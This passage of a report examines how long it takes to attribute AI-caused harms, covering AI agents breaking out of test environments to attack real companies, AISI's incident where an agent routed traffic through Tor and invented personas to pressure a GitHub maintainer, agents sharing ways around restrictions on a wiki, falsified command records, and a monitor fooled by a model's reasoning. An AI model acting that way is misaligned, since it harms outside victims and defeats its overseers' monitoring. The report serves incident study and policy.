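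Checking whether the model had reached the internet was more useful. A model in a sealed test should never do so, so any sign of a connection is worth investigating, even if the attack looks normal.

### The first search and the second

Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it had an AI agent do the searching for its first review. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and staff noticed them only while assembling material for METR, which is to investigate the incidents independently. The mistake was apparently in deciding which transcripts to examine, so a more careful review of the 141,006 would not have uncovered an intrusion recorded elsewhere.

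Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. They included tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training runs and the logs of subagents (agents to which another agent delegates work). The search had two stages:

1. **Filter everything.** A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%.
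2. **Read what remains.** Claude reviewed those 9.2 million for signs of an intrusion.

The first stage has to be cheap enough to run on everything. It can afford many false alarms because the second stage will reject them, but anything it misses is lost. If the first stage passes on a share *s*₁ of real intrusions and the second recognises a share *s*₂ of those, the search as a whole finds

*s* = *s*₁ × *s*₂

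With both at 95%, the search would find about 90% of intrusions.

#### What "none found" can show

The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity". This is good evidence that such intrusions were rare in the transcripts Anthropic searched, but weaker evidence that there were no more.

Finding the four known cases again is a useful check, but four cases are too few to show that the search finds nearly all intrusions. A search with an 80% chance of finding each intrusion would still find all four 41% of the time, and one with a 50% chance would do so about once in 16 attempts. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it broadened its search, so they may have been easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of intrusion.

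The second stage can also fail, because an AI reviewer can accept a false explanation. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, designed mainly to catch sabotage, on the first three incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. When staff removed the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning would not always help, since the same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written that it was causing harm. Anthropic used a different scan on the 9.2 million transcripts, and that scan did find the Mythos 5 incident. Still, the monitor results suggest that reviewing each transcript both with and without the reasoning would be safer.

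The search also leaves out less serious cases, and it could cover only transcripts that Anthropic still had. Those transcripts may not include intrusions during tests that other organisations ran on their own systems.

### A same-day investigation in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of this kind during Anthropic's first review. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, on the morning of 28 July its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the staff running the test began reading the agent's activity. They found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, and they stopped every run within about an hour of the alert.

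The harmful behaviour began on 25 July, so private attribution of the first agent took about three days. AISI published its findings on 4 August, ten days after the behaviour began.

Over the following hours and days, staff reviewed all 122 runs of the test, which involved seven models. They found 19 actions outside the test's scope, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI could attribute each action to a model because it had started every run and knew which model was in each.

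Someone working only from GitHub would have found this much harder. In the most serious case, the agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused but, like Shambaugh, could see only accounts that anyone might have opened. One agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. An outsider who traced one of these accounts to one agent could have blamed that agent for another's actions.

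AISI was quick partly because the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and the traffic set off a general security alert. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. An agent that did similar things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer, and AISI has been auditing its past tests for such cases.

Anthropic's first-stage filter would not have helped AISI much, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so web addresses would have appeared even in runs that went as planned. Staff could examine all 122 runs anyway, but an organisation with millions of such transcripts would need a different way to narrow the search, such as looking for new accounts or messages sent to strangers.

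### Meta's missing dates

On 5 August, Meta became the next company to disclose an intrusion during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that a model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an explanation also reported in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Neither article gives the date of the intrusion or the date Meta learned of it, so the delay between the two cannot be calculated.

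Irregular says it had fixed the underlying problem before Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July, so at least six days, and possibly several months, passed between the intrusion and Meta's statement.

The model's identity is also uncertain. The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that it was Muse Spark 1.1, but the statement Reuters quotes refers only to one of Meta's models. Two days later, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive as though Meta itself had named Muse Spark 1.1. She asked for a time-stamped timeline by 7 September showing when the model first acted without authorisation, when Meta detected this and when it notified the victim. Meta does not appear to have published one.

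The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page dates the incident to 5 August, the day of the disclosure. The delay would be zero if measured from that date.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes how outsiders exploited an AI-assisted tool for recovering Instagram accounts. Meta's filing with the Maine Attorney General dates the breach to 17 April, its discovery to 31 May and the notice to users to 19 June. Discovery therefore took 44 days, and users received notice 63 days after the breach. Maine's form has a separate field for each of these dates, whereas a company can leave them out of a press statement.

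### Victims who did not know to ask

Irregular found that models belonging to several of its customers had attacked the website of the real company that Opus 4.7 mistook for its target. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had exploited a real site with the same name as a fictional target. During its own attack, Opus 4.7 found user accounts such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind.

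If the website's owner had investigated, it might have found traces of several models run by different companies and mistaken them for a single intruder. The techniques would not have shown that the attackers were AI systems, since human hackers also exploit weak passwords and exposed login details. To separate the attacks, the owner would have needed records from each company, and it had no reason to approach any of them. A canary search has the same limitation, because it begins only when a victim or an authority knows that an agent is active.

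Outsiders sometimes find such activity without a complaint from the victim. On 4 September, the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had left about 18,000 posts on DSEwiki, a little-known German wiki, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. The posts were public and the agents had identified themselves as OpenAI's. OpenAI confirmed this within days. Attribution was easy once someone had read the posts, but thousands had accumulated before anyone outside OpenAI reported them.

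Anthropic discovered the April intrusion only because an attack on Hugging Face by another company's agents became public and prompted it to search old logs. Anthropic then alerted Irregular, which told OpenAI about the other website two days later. Anthropic could have run the same search in May, but it had no plan to do so, and neither of the organisations it first reached could have asked for one.

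## Logging and reporting duties

Anthropic could find a January intrusion in August because it still had the transcripts, which it does not appear to have been legally required to keep. The EU has passed rules that will require some companies to keep logs, and the EU, California and New York have laws on reporting serious incidents. These laws would have done little to speed up attribution in the cases so far, because many of the systems involved fall outside them, some of the rules have not taken effect, and a company's reporting deadline may start only when it knows that its own model was involved.

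### The EU's logging rules

The EU AI Act requires logs only for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that qualify, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and decisions about public benefits. AI can also be high-risk as part of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that already needs safety checks under laws listed in Annex I. The Act divides the duties between the provider (roughly the vendor), which supplies the system under its own name, and the deployer (roughly the operator), which uses it professionally.

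| Article | Duty | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life | For most systems, no list of what an entry must contain |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs for at least six months | Only logs under its control, and data protection law may require a different period |
| 21 | The provider gives authorities access to the logs on a reasoned request | Only logs under its control, and no right of access for victims |
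| 26(6) | The deployer keeps the logs for at least six months | The same limits as Article 19 |

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and major changes, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer. Providers must largely decide for themselves which events those are, except for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognize faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who checked the result. If police arrested the wrong person, an authority could use such a log to find out which image caused the error and who approved the match.

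The phrase "under their control" matters because a provider may hold no logs if its customer runs the software on the customer's own servers. The deployer then has the only copy and may also have the most to gain from deleting it.

#### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The EU postponed these rules shortly before they were due to apply. The amendments were published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The current dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*.

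| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models, including incident reports | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 73, on reporting incidents that involve high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26 for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The reporting duty in Article 73 of the Act now applies, but the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the duty as in force since August for many Annex I products. A company might reasonably ask how it can owe reports on high-risk systems when the rules defining them do not yet apply.

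The EU AI Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on reporting serious incidents under Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) but does not appear to have issued a final version.

#### What an agent's log would need

An agent makes a chain of decisions, and a list of its actions may not show which one caused the harm. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, illustrates the problem with an artificial chain of four steps, numbered 0 to 3. Steps 0, 1 and 2 are coin flips that give 0 or 1. Step 1 represents retrieving a document, and step 3 is the tool call that acts on it. Step 3 copies step 1 nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise. Steps 0 and 2 have no influence on anything. The outcome is

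*y* = 0.5*a*₁ + 0.5*a*₃

where *a*₁ and *a*₃ are the results of steps 1 and 3. Suppose both were 1 in the real run, so *y* was 1. To measure how much a step mattered, an investigator flips it again, lets the later steps rerun and compares the average outcome with the real one. For step 1 the average is 0.5, a fall of 0.5. But the average is also 0.5 for step 0, because rerunning the chain from there flips step 1 again as well. A step that did nothing looks exactly as important as the decisive one.

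If the log includes the random numbers from the original run, the investigator can avoid this by reusing them for the later steps. Step 0 then has no effect, while step 1 still has an effect of 0.5. The method still fails in about one run in ten, when step 3 reversed step 1. In those runs *y* is 0.5 whatever happens at step 1, so this decisive step also appears to have no effect.

Mahale has not tested the method on a deployed agent, but the example is a good reason to doubt that an ordinary list of actions would show which step was at fault, even though such a list might well satisfy Article 12. Mahale also points out that people have had a right to an explanation of certain AI-assisted decisions since August 2026, more than a year before companies must keep the logs that could support one.

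### Reporting deadlines

The EU has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems (Article 73) and for the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk" (Article 55). Article 55 requires the developers of these models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply, specifies how many days that means.

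| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline | Starts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The provider or deployer learns of the incident |
| Article 73 | Death | 10 days | As above |
| Article 73 | Other serious incidents | 15 days | As above |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer learns that its model was involved |
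| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above |
| EU code | Death | 10 days | As above |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | As above |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred |

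Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* describes New York's deadline as stricter than Europe's. That is true for most incidents but not for disruption of critical infrastructure. New York's law also covers far fewer kinds of harm.

Under the EU code, the reporting deadline starts when a company privately attributes an incident to its system. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so if the code applied, its first report was due by 25 July. The deadline could not have shortened the 11 days OpenAI took to make that link, and it never starts for a company that doesn't connect an incident with its model.

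The code asks developers to look for incidents, including in media reports and incident databases, and to tell outsiders how to report them. A developer that took this part of the code seriously might have checked its own agents as soon as Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

#### What happens after a report

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives evidence some protection. The provider must investigate promptly, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

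A first report under the code must include the model involved, the chain of events, and the incident's start and end dates or the best approximations. Meta left those dates out of its August statement, and it declined to sign the code in 2025. Developers must update the report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and submit a final report, with an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving it. They must keep the documentation for at least five years, but this covers only what they gather about an incident they have recognised. It would not preserve the ordinary logs in which someone might discover an incident later.

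### How the rules fit the cases

| System | EU logging rules | EU incident reports | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Only when supplied for a high-risk use | Yes, if the model has systemic risk and the harm is serious | Only for a critical safety incident |
| Voice tools | Only when supplied for a high-risk use | Unlikely, because most voice models are too small | Unlikely, for the same reason |
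| Self-hosted agents | Usually none for a private user | Possibly by the model's developer, if it learns of the harm | Possibly by the model's developer |
| Unreleased models | Generally none before release | Disputed | Possible, since release is not a condition |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher. The models behind Grok and ChatGPT may well qualify, but a voice cloner such as ElevenLabs is much less likely to. Even if a model qualifies, a false statement about a solar company would probably not count as a serious incident. Sexual images made without consent are more likely to count, because serious incidents can include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

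The election robocall is a harder case. Annex III includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but this depends on the use the provider intended, and ElevenLabs sells a general voice tool. Someone in Europe who repurposed such a tool to influence votes could legally become the provider and be responsible for the logs, but that would be little help in finding a person who is trying to hide.

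The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Shambaugh, might also have had no logging or reporting duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists exemptions for people who use AI in a purely personal activity and for much open-source software. The operator's "social experiment" may not have been purely personal, but an agent that proposes code changes is not obviously high-risk.

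The Dutch benefits algorithm and TruDi, the surgical navigation system, are the clearest candidates for logging. Even with TruDi, a stroke like the one in 2023 would not need a report under Article 73, which leaves most medical device incidents to the EU's separate rules for those products.

#### Models that nobody has released

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, but it does cover tests in real-world conditions. The provision on real-world tests fits a planned trial better than a model's escape from a test environment. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers disagree about what happens when a model leaves a supposedly sealed environment and attacks real systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, adds that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased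 model that did most of the damage.

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The case for a legal duty to report rested partly on the fact that a few of the agents used a publicly available model. It would have been weaker if every agent had used the unreleased model, even though the harm would have been the same.

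The American laws do not depend on release, but their definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, New York adopted California's definition. It has four categories:

- access to or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a model against its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

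Only the last could plausibly cover the Hugging Face attack, and Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubted that it did in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have been deceptive or might simply have used every available means to solve the task. The test was designed to measure hacking skill rather than to provoke an escape, which favoured a duty to report. But the attack caused no injuries and limited financial loss, which made increased catastrophic risk difficult to show.

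Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before METR published evidence that some agents had falsified records of their own commands. That evidence strengthens the claim of deception, but the catastrophic-risk condition is still a serious obstacle. A developer may also need a full investigation to know whether it has met these conditions, even though the report is meant to start that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would rather base the reporting duty on unexpected behaviour or failed safeguards, and require little detail at first.

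#### Reports in practice

OpenAI also filed an EU report about its agents' posts on the German wiki. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission confirmed receiving it but would not say when it arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. The activity took place in the spring, and Reuters found that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks before OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Since there was no theft or measurable harm, it is also unclear which of the code's deadlines applied, if any.

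*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. The first reports had evidently not included everything the Commission wanted to know.

A reporting system that relies on developers will miss whatever they fail to notice, and it was outsiders who found the wiki. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine American industries and recommends collecting reports from several groups. Researchers have estimated that US aviation authorities receive reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, through one main system and at least ten others. However, an aircraft collision leaves physical evidence, while someone reading an agent's posts may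 not know whose agent it is.

Wei and Heim also found that reporting systems rarely work both for learning from incidents and for punishing those responsible, because the prospect of fines discourages reporting. The Commission has tried to reassure companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer could be fined for failing to report, but it also has reason to worry about how regulators will use a candid report.

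### How long a log needs to last

The value of a six-month minimum depends on how long investigators take. Suppose they attribute half of all cases within *M* days and the chance of solving an open case is the same every day. If a vendor deletes logs after *L* days, the share of cases in which the log still exists at attribution is

*S* = 1 − 2^(−*L*/*M*)

With a median delay of 120 days, a 30-day log still exists in 16% of cases and a 180-day log in 65%. To reach 90%, the vendor would have to keep logs for about 399 days. The answer changes a lot with the median:

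| Median delay | 30-day log still exists | 180-day log still exists |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 98% |
| 120 days | 16% | 65% |
| 365 days | 6% | 29% |

These figures assume that the relevant log entry dates from the first harmful act, that the vendor deletes it exactly on schedule, that nobody asks the vendor to save it before then, and that someone eventually attributes every case. A victim who complains promptly to the right company may get the log preserved long before anyone knows who was responsible. If the harm continues for months, recent entries may survive after the earliest have been deleted.

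The constant rate is the least realistic assumption, because investigators tend to solve easy cases quickly and leave the hard ones open. Suppose 40% of cases have a median delay of 10 days and the rest have a median of 456 days. The overall median is still 120 days, but logs kept for 30 days would still exist at attribution in 38% of cases, and logs kept for 180 days in 54%. Extending retention from 30 to 180 days would therefore add 17 percentage points, compared with 49 under a constant rate.

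The formula also doesn't account for cases where the log is the only way to find the operator, as it might have been for MJ Rathbun. In those cases, deleting the log after 30 days could make attribution impossible when it would otherwise only have been slow.

A company that kept transcripts for only six months would have lost those from Anthropic's January intrusion before August. ElevenLabs reportedly found the robocall account within six days, well inside a 30-day limit.

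### The privacy objection

Keeping logs six times as long means storing about six times as many conversations, nearly all from people who have harmed nobody. Users tell chatbots about illnesses, legal troubles and affairs. A thief or an overreaching government could exploit these records, and logs kept to trace a crime may be used for other purposes.

On 13 May 2025, in a copyright case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and the other publishers suing OpenAI wanted evidence of how ChatGPT had used their articles. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, so the order required it to keep chats that a very large number of users unconnected to the lawsuit had chosen to delete. The order did not cover business customers whose contracts provided for zero data retention,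 under which OpenAI did not store their inputs and outputs.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September, after 136 days, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. But OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already saved. In November Wang ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

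Removing names protects people only partly, because a chat may contain enough detail about its author to identify them. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on reversing such anonymisation. The EU's logging rules make some allowance for the conflict between keeping logs and protecting privacy, since the six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

Vendors can preserve evidence without making every conversation available for years. They can run a search themselves and disclose only a match, as in the canary protocol, or preserve specific logs when a victim or the police ask. Preserving specific logs is much less intrusive than the ChatGPT order, but the request has to reach the right vendor before it deletes the logs, and MJ Rathbun's victim did not know which vendors were involved.

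Vendors could also delete the text early but keep the account, the time and a hash of each message. A victim with an exact copy of a message could then ask the vendor to look for a matching hash. This would fail if the operator had changed a single character, and anyone with access to the hashes could guess short messages and check the guesses against them. The method would work better for a long defamatory article than for a cloned voice on a compressed phone call.

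Some vendors combine zero retention with monitoring. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes one such system, which Anthropic introduced in September. Automated checks can catch abuse as it happens without leaving a large archive of conversations. But if a check misses something and the vendor keeps no other record, nobody can go back and search the conversations when a victim comes forward. Anthropic was able to discover its monitor's mistake about Mythos 5 only because the transcripts still existed.

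For ordinary consumer chats, keeping logs briefly, with a fast way to preserve specific ones, seems easier to justify than keeping everyone's full text for six months. Longer retention seems easier to justify for an agent that can attack other people's computers, because its records may contain less about private lives and its victims may take months to notice an attack.

### When one party controls the recorder

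A detailed record may not help if the company holding it does not hand it over. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The driver, George McGee, had been reaching for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The dispute in *Benavides v. Tesla* was about what Autopilot had done and how much responsibility Tesla shared with McGee, not about which product was involved. Evidence at trial showed that the car had sent Tesla a file of crash data within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy. Police asked Tesla for data in 2019 but did not get that file, and Tesla later told the plaintiffs that it could not find it.

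The plaintiffs' experts eventually recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer, which showed that the upload had taken place. Tesla then located the file on its servers. Its lawyers said the company had handled the data clumsily but had not hidden it on purpose. The plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue that Autopilot had been steering and had given McGee no urgent warning to take over.

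On 1 August 2025, 2,290 days after the crash, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It awarded $129 million in compensation, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal, but no appellate decision appears to be public.

No one can know how much sooner the case would have ended if Tesla had produced the file in 2019. The parties would still have disagreed about McGee's responsibility and the design of Autopilot, but the plaintiffs would not have needed experts to prove that the evidence existed. Police or the plaintiffs needed a way to verify what the car had sent and to obtain a copy. A retention law alone would not have given them that, because it would only have required Tesla to keep the file, which it had done.

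American crash-reporting rules have a similar weakness, because the deadline starts when the company receives notice of a crash. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was active within 30 seconds of the impact. The deadline for the most serious crashes was originally one day, and NHTSA extended it to five days in June 2025.

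A manufacturer whose cars transmit data automatically may learn of a crash within minutes, while another may not learn of one until a customer complains. The second manufacturer can report much later, or not at all, without missing its deadline. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold details as confidential. Tesla has routinely asked it to withhold the software version and the description of the crash, which are among the most useful details for working out what the system did.

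In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. NHTSA could spot the delays because Tesla eventually filed the reports. If the fault had kept Tesla from ever filing a report, NHTSA would have needed another source, such as the police or the injured person, to learn that one was missing.

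## How long attribution took across the cases

Eleven of the incidents have dates good enough to compare. Someone has publicly named the AI system in nine of them, but a court has held someone responsible in only one. Delays in the table start from the first harmful act. "Open" marks a censored case, in which nobody had publicly made that attribution by 5 December 2026.

| Case | First harmful act | Detection | System named publicly | Operator named publicly | Legal finding |
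|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire robocall | 21 January 2024 | Same day | 4 days | 33 days | 670 days |
| Arup fraud | Mid-January 2024 | By 29 January 2024 | Open at about 1,055 days | Open at about 1,055 days | None |
| Google's summaries of Wolf River | By 2 September 2024 | About 2 September 2024 | 0 days | 0 days | None at 824 days |
| Grok images | 25 December 2025 | Same day | 0 days | Varies by user | None at 345 days |
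| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | By 9 September 2026 | 221 to 251 days | 221 to 251 days | None |
| MJ Rathbun | 11 February 2026 | By 12 February 2026 | Open at 297 days | Open at 297 days | None |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Probably April 2026 | Probably 27 July 2026 or later | 91 to 120 days | 91 to 120 days | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April to 23 July 2026 | Within an hour, by PyPI | 7 to 120 days | 7 to 120 days | None |
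| Anthropic's research model | Probably June 2026 | Probably 27 July 2026 or later | 30 to 59 days | 30 to 59 days | None |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 9 July 2026 | About 11 July 2026 | 12 days | 12 days | None |
| AISI's test | 25 July 2026 | 28 July 2026, by AISI itself | 10 days | 10 days | None |

Some of these entries depend on a judgement. Anthropic's four incidents count separately because each had its own model, victim and starting date. The four Opus 4.7 runs count once because they hit the same company, and AISI's ten runs count once because AISI reported them as a single incident. The MJ Rathbun case stays open because only the agent software, OpenClaw, has been identified so far, not the model. Google may have shown its false statement before Wolf River found it, but the delay is zero either way because the product was visible on the page.

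The detection date for Hugging Face comes from Tom's Hardware, which cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. For the robocall, the table uses 23 February 2024, when the public learned about Kramer, rather than 6 February, when New Hampshire named an intermediary.

The table omits two other incidents because it is unclear when they began. Meta has not said when its model broke into another company's service, and Anthropic has not said when the espionage campaign it detected in September 2025 began.

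### Estimating the median

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates a typical delay without leaving out the two open cases. Medical researchers use it because some patients are still alive when a study ends, so nobody knows how long they will live. Here, a case "survives" until someone publicly names the system. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains that survival data usually contain many early events and a few late ones, which is why researchers seldom report the mean.

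The calculation has five steps:

1. Put the known delays in order. Where only a range is known, use its midpoint, which gives 45, 64, 106 and 236 days for Anthropic's incidents.
2. For each delay, count the cases that were still open just before it.
3. Work out what share of those cases stayed open past that day.
4. Multiply that share by the result from the previous row. A case can be open after day 12 only if it also stayed open on days 0, 4 and 10.
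5. Find the first day on which the running share is half or less. That day is the median.

| Day | Open just before | New attributions | Share staying open | Running share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2 | 9/11 | 81.8% |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 72.7% |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 63.6% |
| 12 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 54.5% |
| 45 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 45.5% |
| 64 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 36.4% |
| 106 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 27.3% |
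| 236 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 18.2% |

The running share first falls below half on day 45, so the estimated median delay to public system attribution is 45 days. This estimate uses assumed dates for the Mythos 5 and research-model intrusions, and the median could be from 12 to 59 days depending on when they happened. METR's investigation may narrow that range, because Anthropic has given METR wide access to the transcripts.

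In the last row, two cases (18.2%) are still open, Arup and MJ Rathbun. Both have been open for longer than any solved case took, so sorting all eleven cases and picking the sixth would give the same median. The method matters more when an open case is recent. For example, AI agents attacked Epoch AI's website in late October 2026, about 40 days ago, and nobody has publicly named the models. If we add that case to the table, 7 of 12 cases (58.3%) are still open after day 12. On day 40 it drops out of the count without being treated as solved, which leaves six open cases. One of those six is solved on day 45, so the running share of open cases falls to 58.3% × 5/6, or 48.6%. This is the first time the share is below half, so the median is still 45 days.

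The method's assumption about cases that drop out is reasonable here, because all open cases drop out on the same calendar date, for a reason unrelated to their chances of being attributed. The way cases got into the table is a much bigger problem.

### How the choice of cases changes the median

The median time to attribution across these eleven cases was 45 days. The cases are hand-picked and well documented, so this is not an estimate for AI harms in general. Even if they were a random sample, the 93% confidence interval for the median would run from 4 to about 236 days.

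The sample is not random, and cases entered it in different ways. The Arup case would be in the table even if no one had identified the fraudsters, because the victim came forward. The intrusions by Opus 4.7 and the research model are there only because Anthropic found and published them. If Anthropic had never searched its logs, they would be missing from the table rather than listed as open.

Small changes to the set of cases have large effects on the results. The ranges below reflect only the uncertainty about Anthropic's dates. For an even number of cases, the median is halfway between the middle two.

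| Change | Number of cases | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 11 | 12 to 59 days |
| Leave out Grok and Google | 9 | 30 to 120 days |
| Treat Anthropic's incidents as one case that began in January | 8 | 11 days |
| Accept OpenClaw as the system in the MJ Rathbun case | 11 | 10 to 12 days |
| Add the Walters suit and both Starbuck suits | 14 | About 9 to 11 days |
| Add Hong Kong's three other recorded deepfake frauds | 14 | About 60 to 120 days |

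Google's search summaries and Grok are identifiable on screen, so nobody had to investigate which system was involved. Leaving them out gives a better idea of how long attribution takes when someone does have to investigate. The median for the other nine cases is 64 days, using midpoint dates.

The median also depends on the mix of cases. Richards and colleagues found that the same organisation had built and deployed the system in almost 45% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. If all of those systems were as easy to identify as Grok, and the remaining 55% of incidents resembled the other nine cases here, the median would be only 4 days. A set of mostly anonymous deepfake scams might have no median, because more than half of its cases could still be open.

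Public operator attribution took slightly longer. Grok is excluded because it had too many users for a single date to apply. With midpoint dates, the median for the other ten cases is 54 days, with a possible range of 32 to 90. The two medians are close because in seven of the ten cases one organisation ran the system and either owned it or knew which model it was using, so a single announcement named both the system and its operator. This would be unusual among frauds and deepfakes, where the operator is normally a customer of the vendor or a stranger to it.

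### Where the time went

The table below ranks the causes of delay by the longest time each one cost in these eleven cases.

| Rank | Cause of delay | Longest time lost | Other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anonymous operator | More than 1,041 days after the police report (Arup) | More than 297 days (MJ Rathbun); 17 days until investigators had a name (robocall) |
| 2 | Disputed legal proof | More than 824 days (Wolf River) | 637 days after the public learned the operator's name (robocall); more than 345 days (Grok) |
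| 3, tied | Nobody noticed | 182 to 251 days (early Opus 4.6) | 85 to 114 days (Opus 4.7) |
| 3, tied | Logs unread or missing | The same 182 to 251 days | The same 85 to 114 days |
| 5 | Evidence split between victim and vendor | About 9 days (Hugging Face) | None measured |
| Unranked | Self-hosted tools | Unknown | None confirmed |

Finding an anonymous operator does not always take years, as the robocall case showed. The delay in the MJ Rathbun case may be due more to the lack of an official investigation than to how well the operator hid. But Hong Kong police can demand records, and after almost three years they have still not announced who defrauded Arup.

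Legal disputes come second, but they delay the legal finding rather than the attribution. They lasted longest in cases where it was obvious from the start which system was involved.

The two causes in third place describe the same months, one from the victims' side and the other from Anthropic's. According to Anthropic, each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so the attacks were over long before anyone looked. If Anthropic had read every transcript within a day of the run and then taken six days to publish, as it did in July, all four delays and the median for the whole table would have been 7 days.

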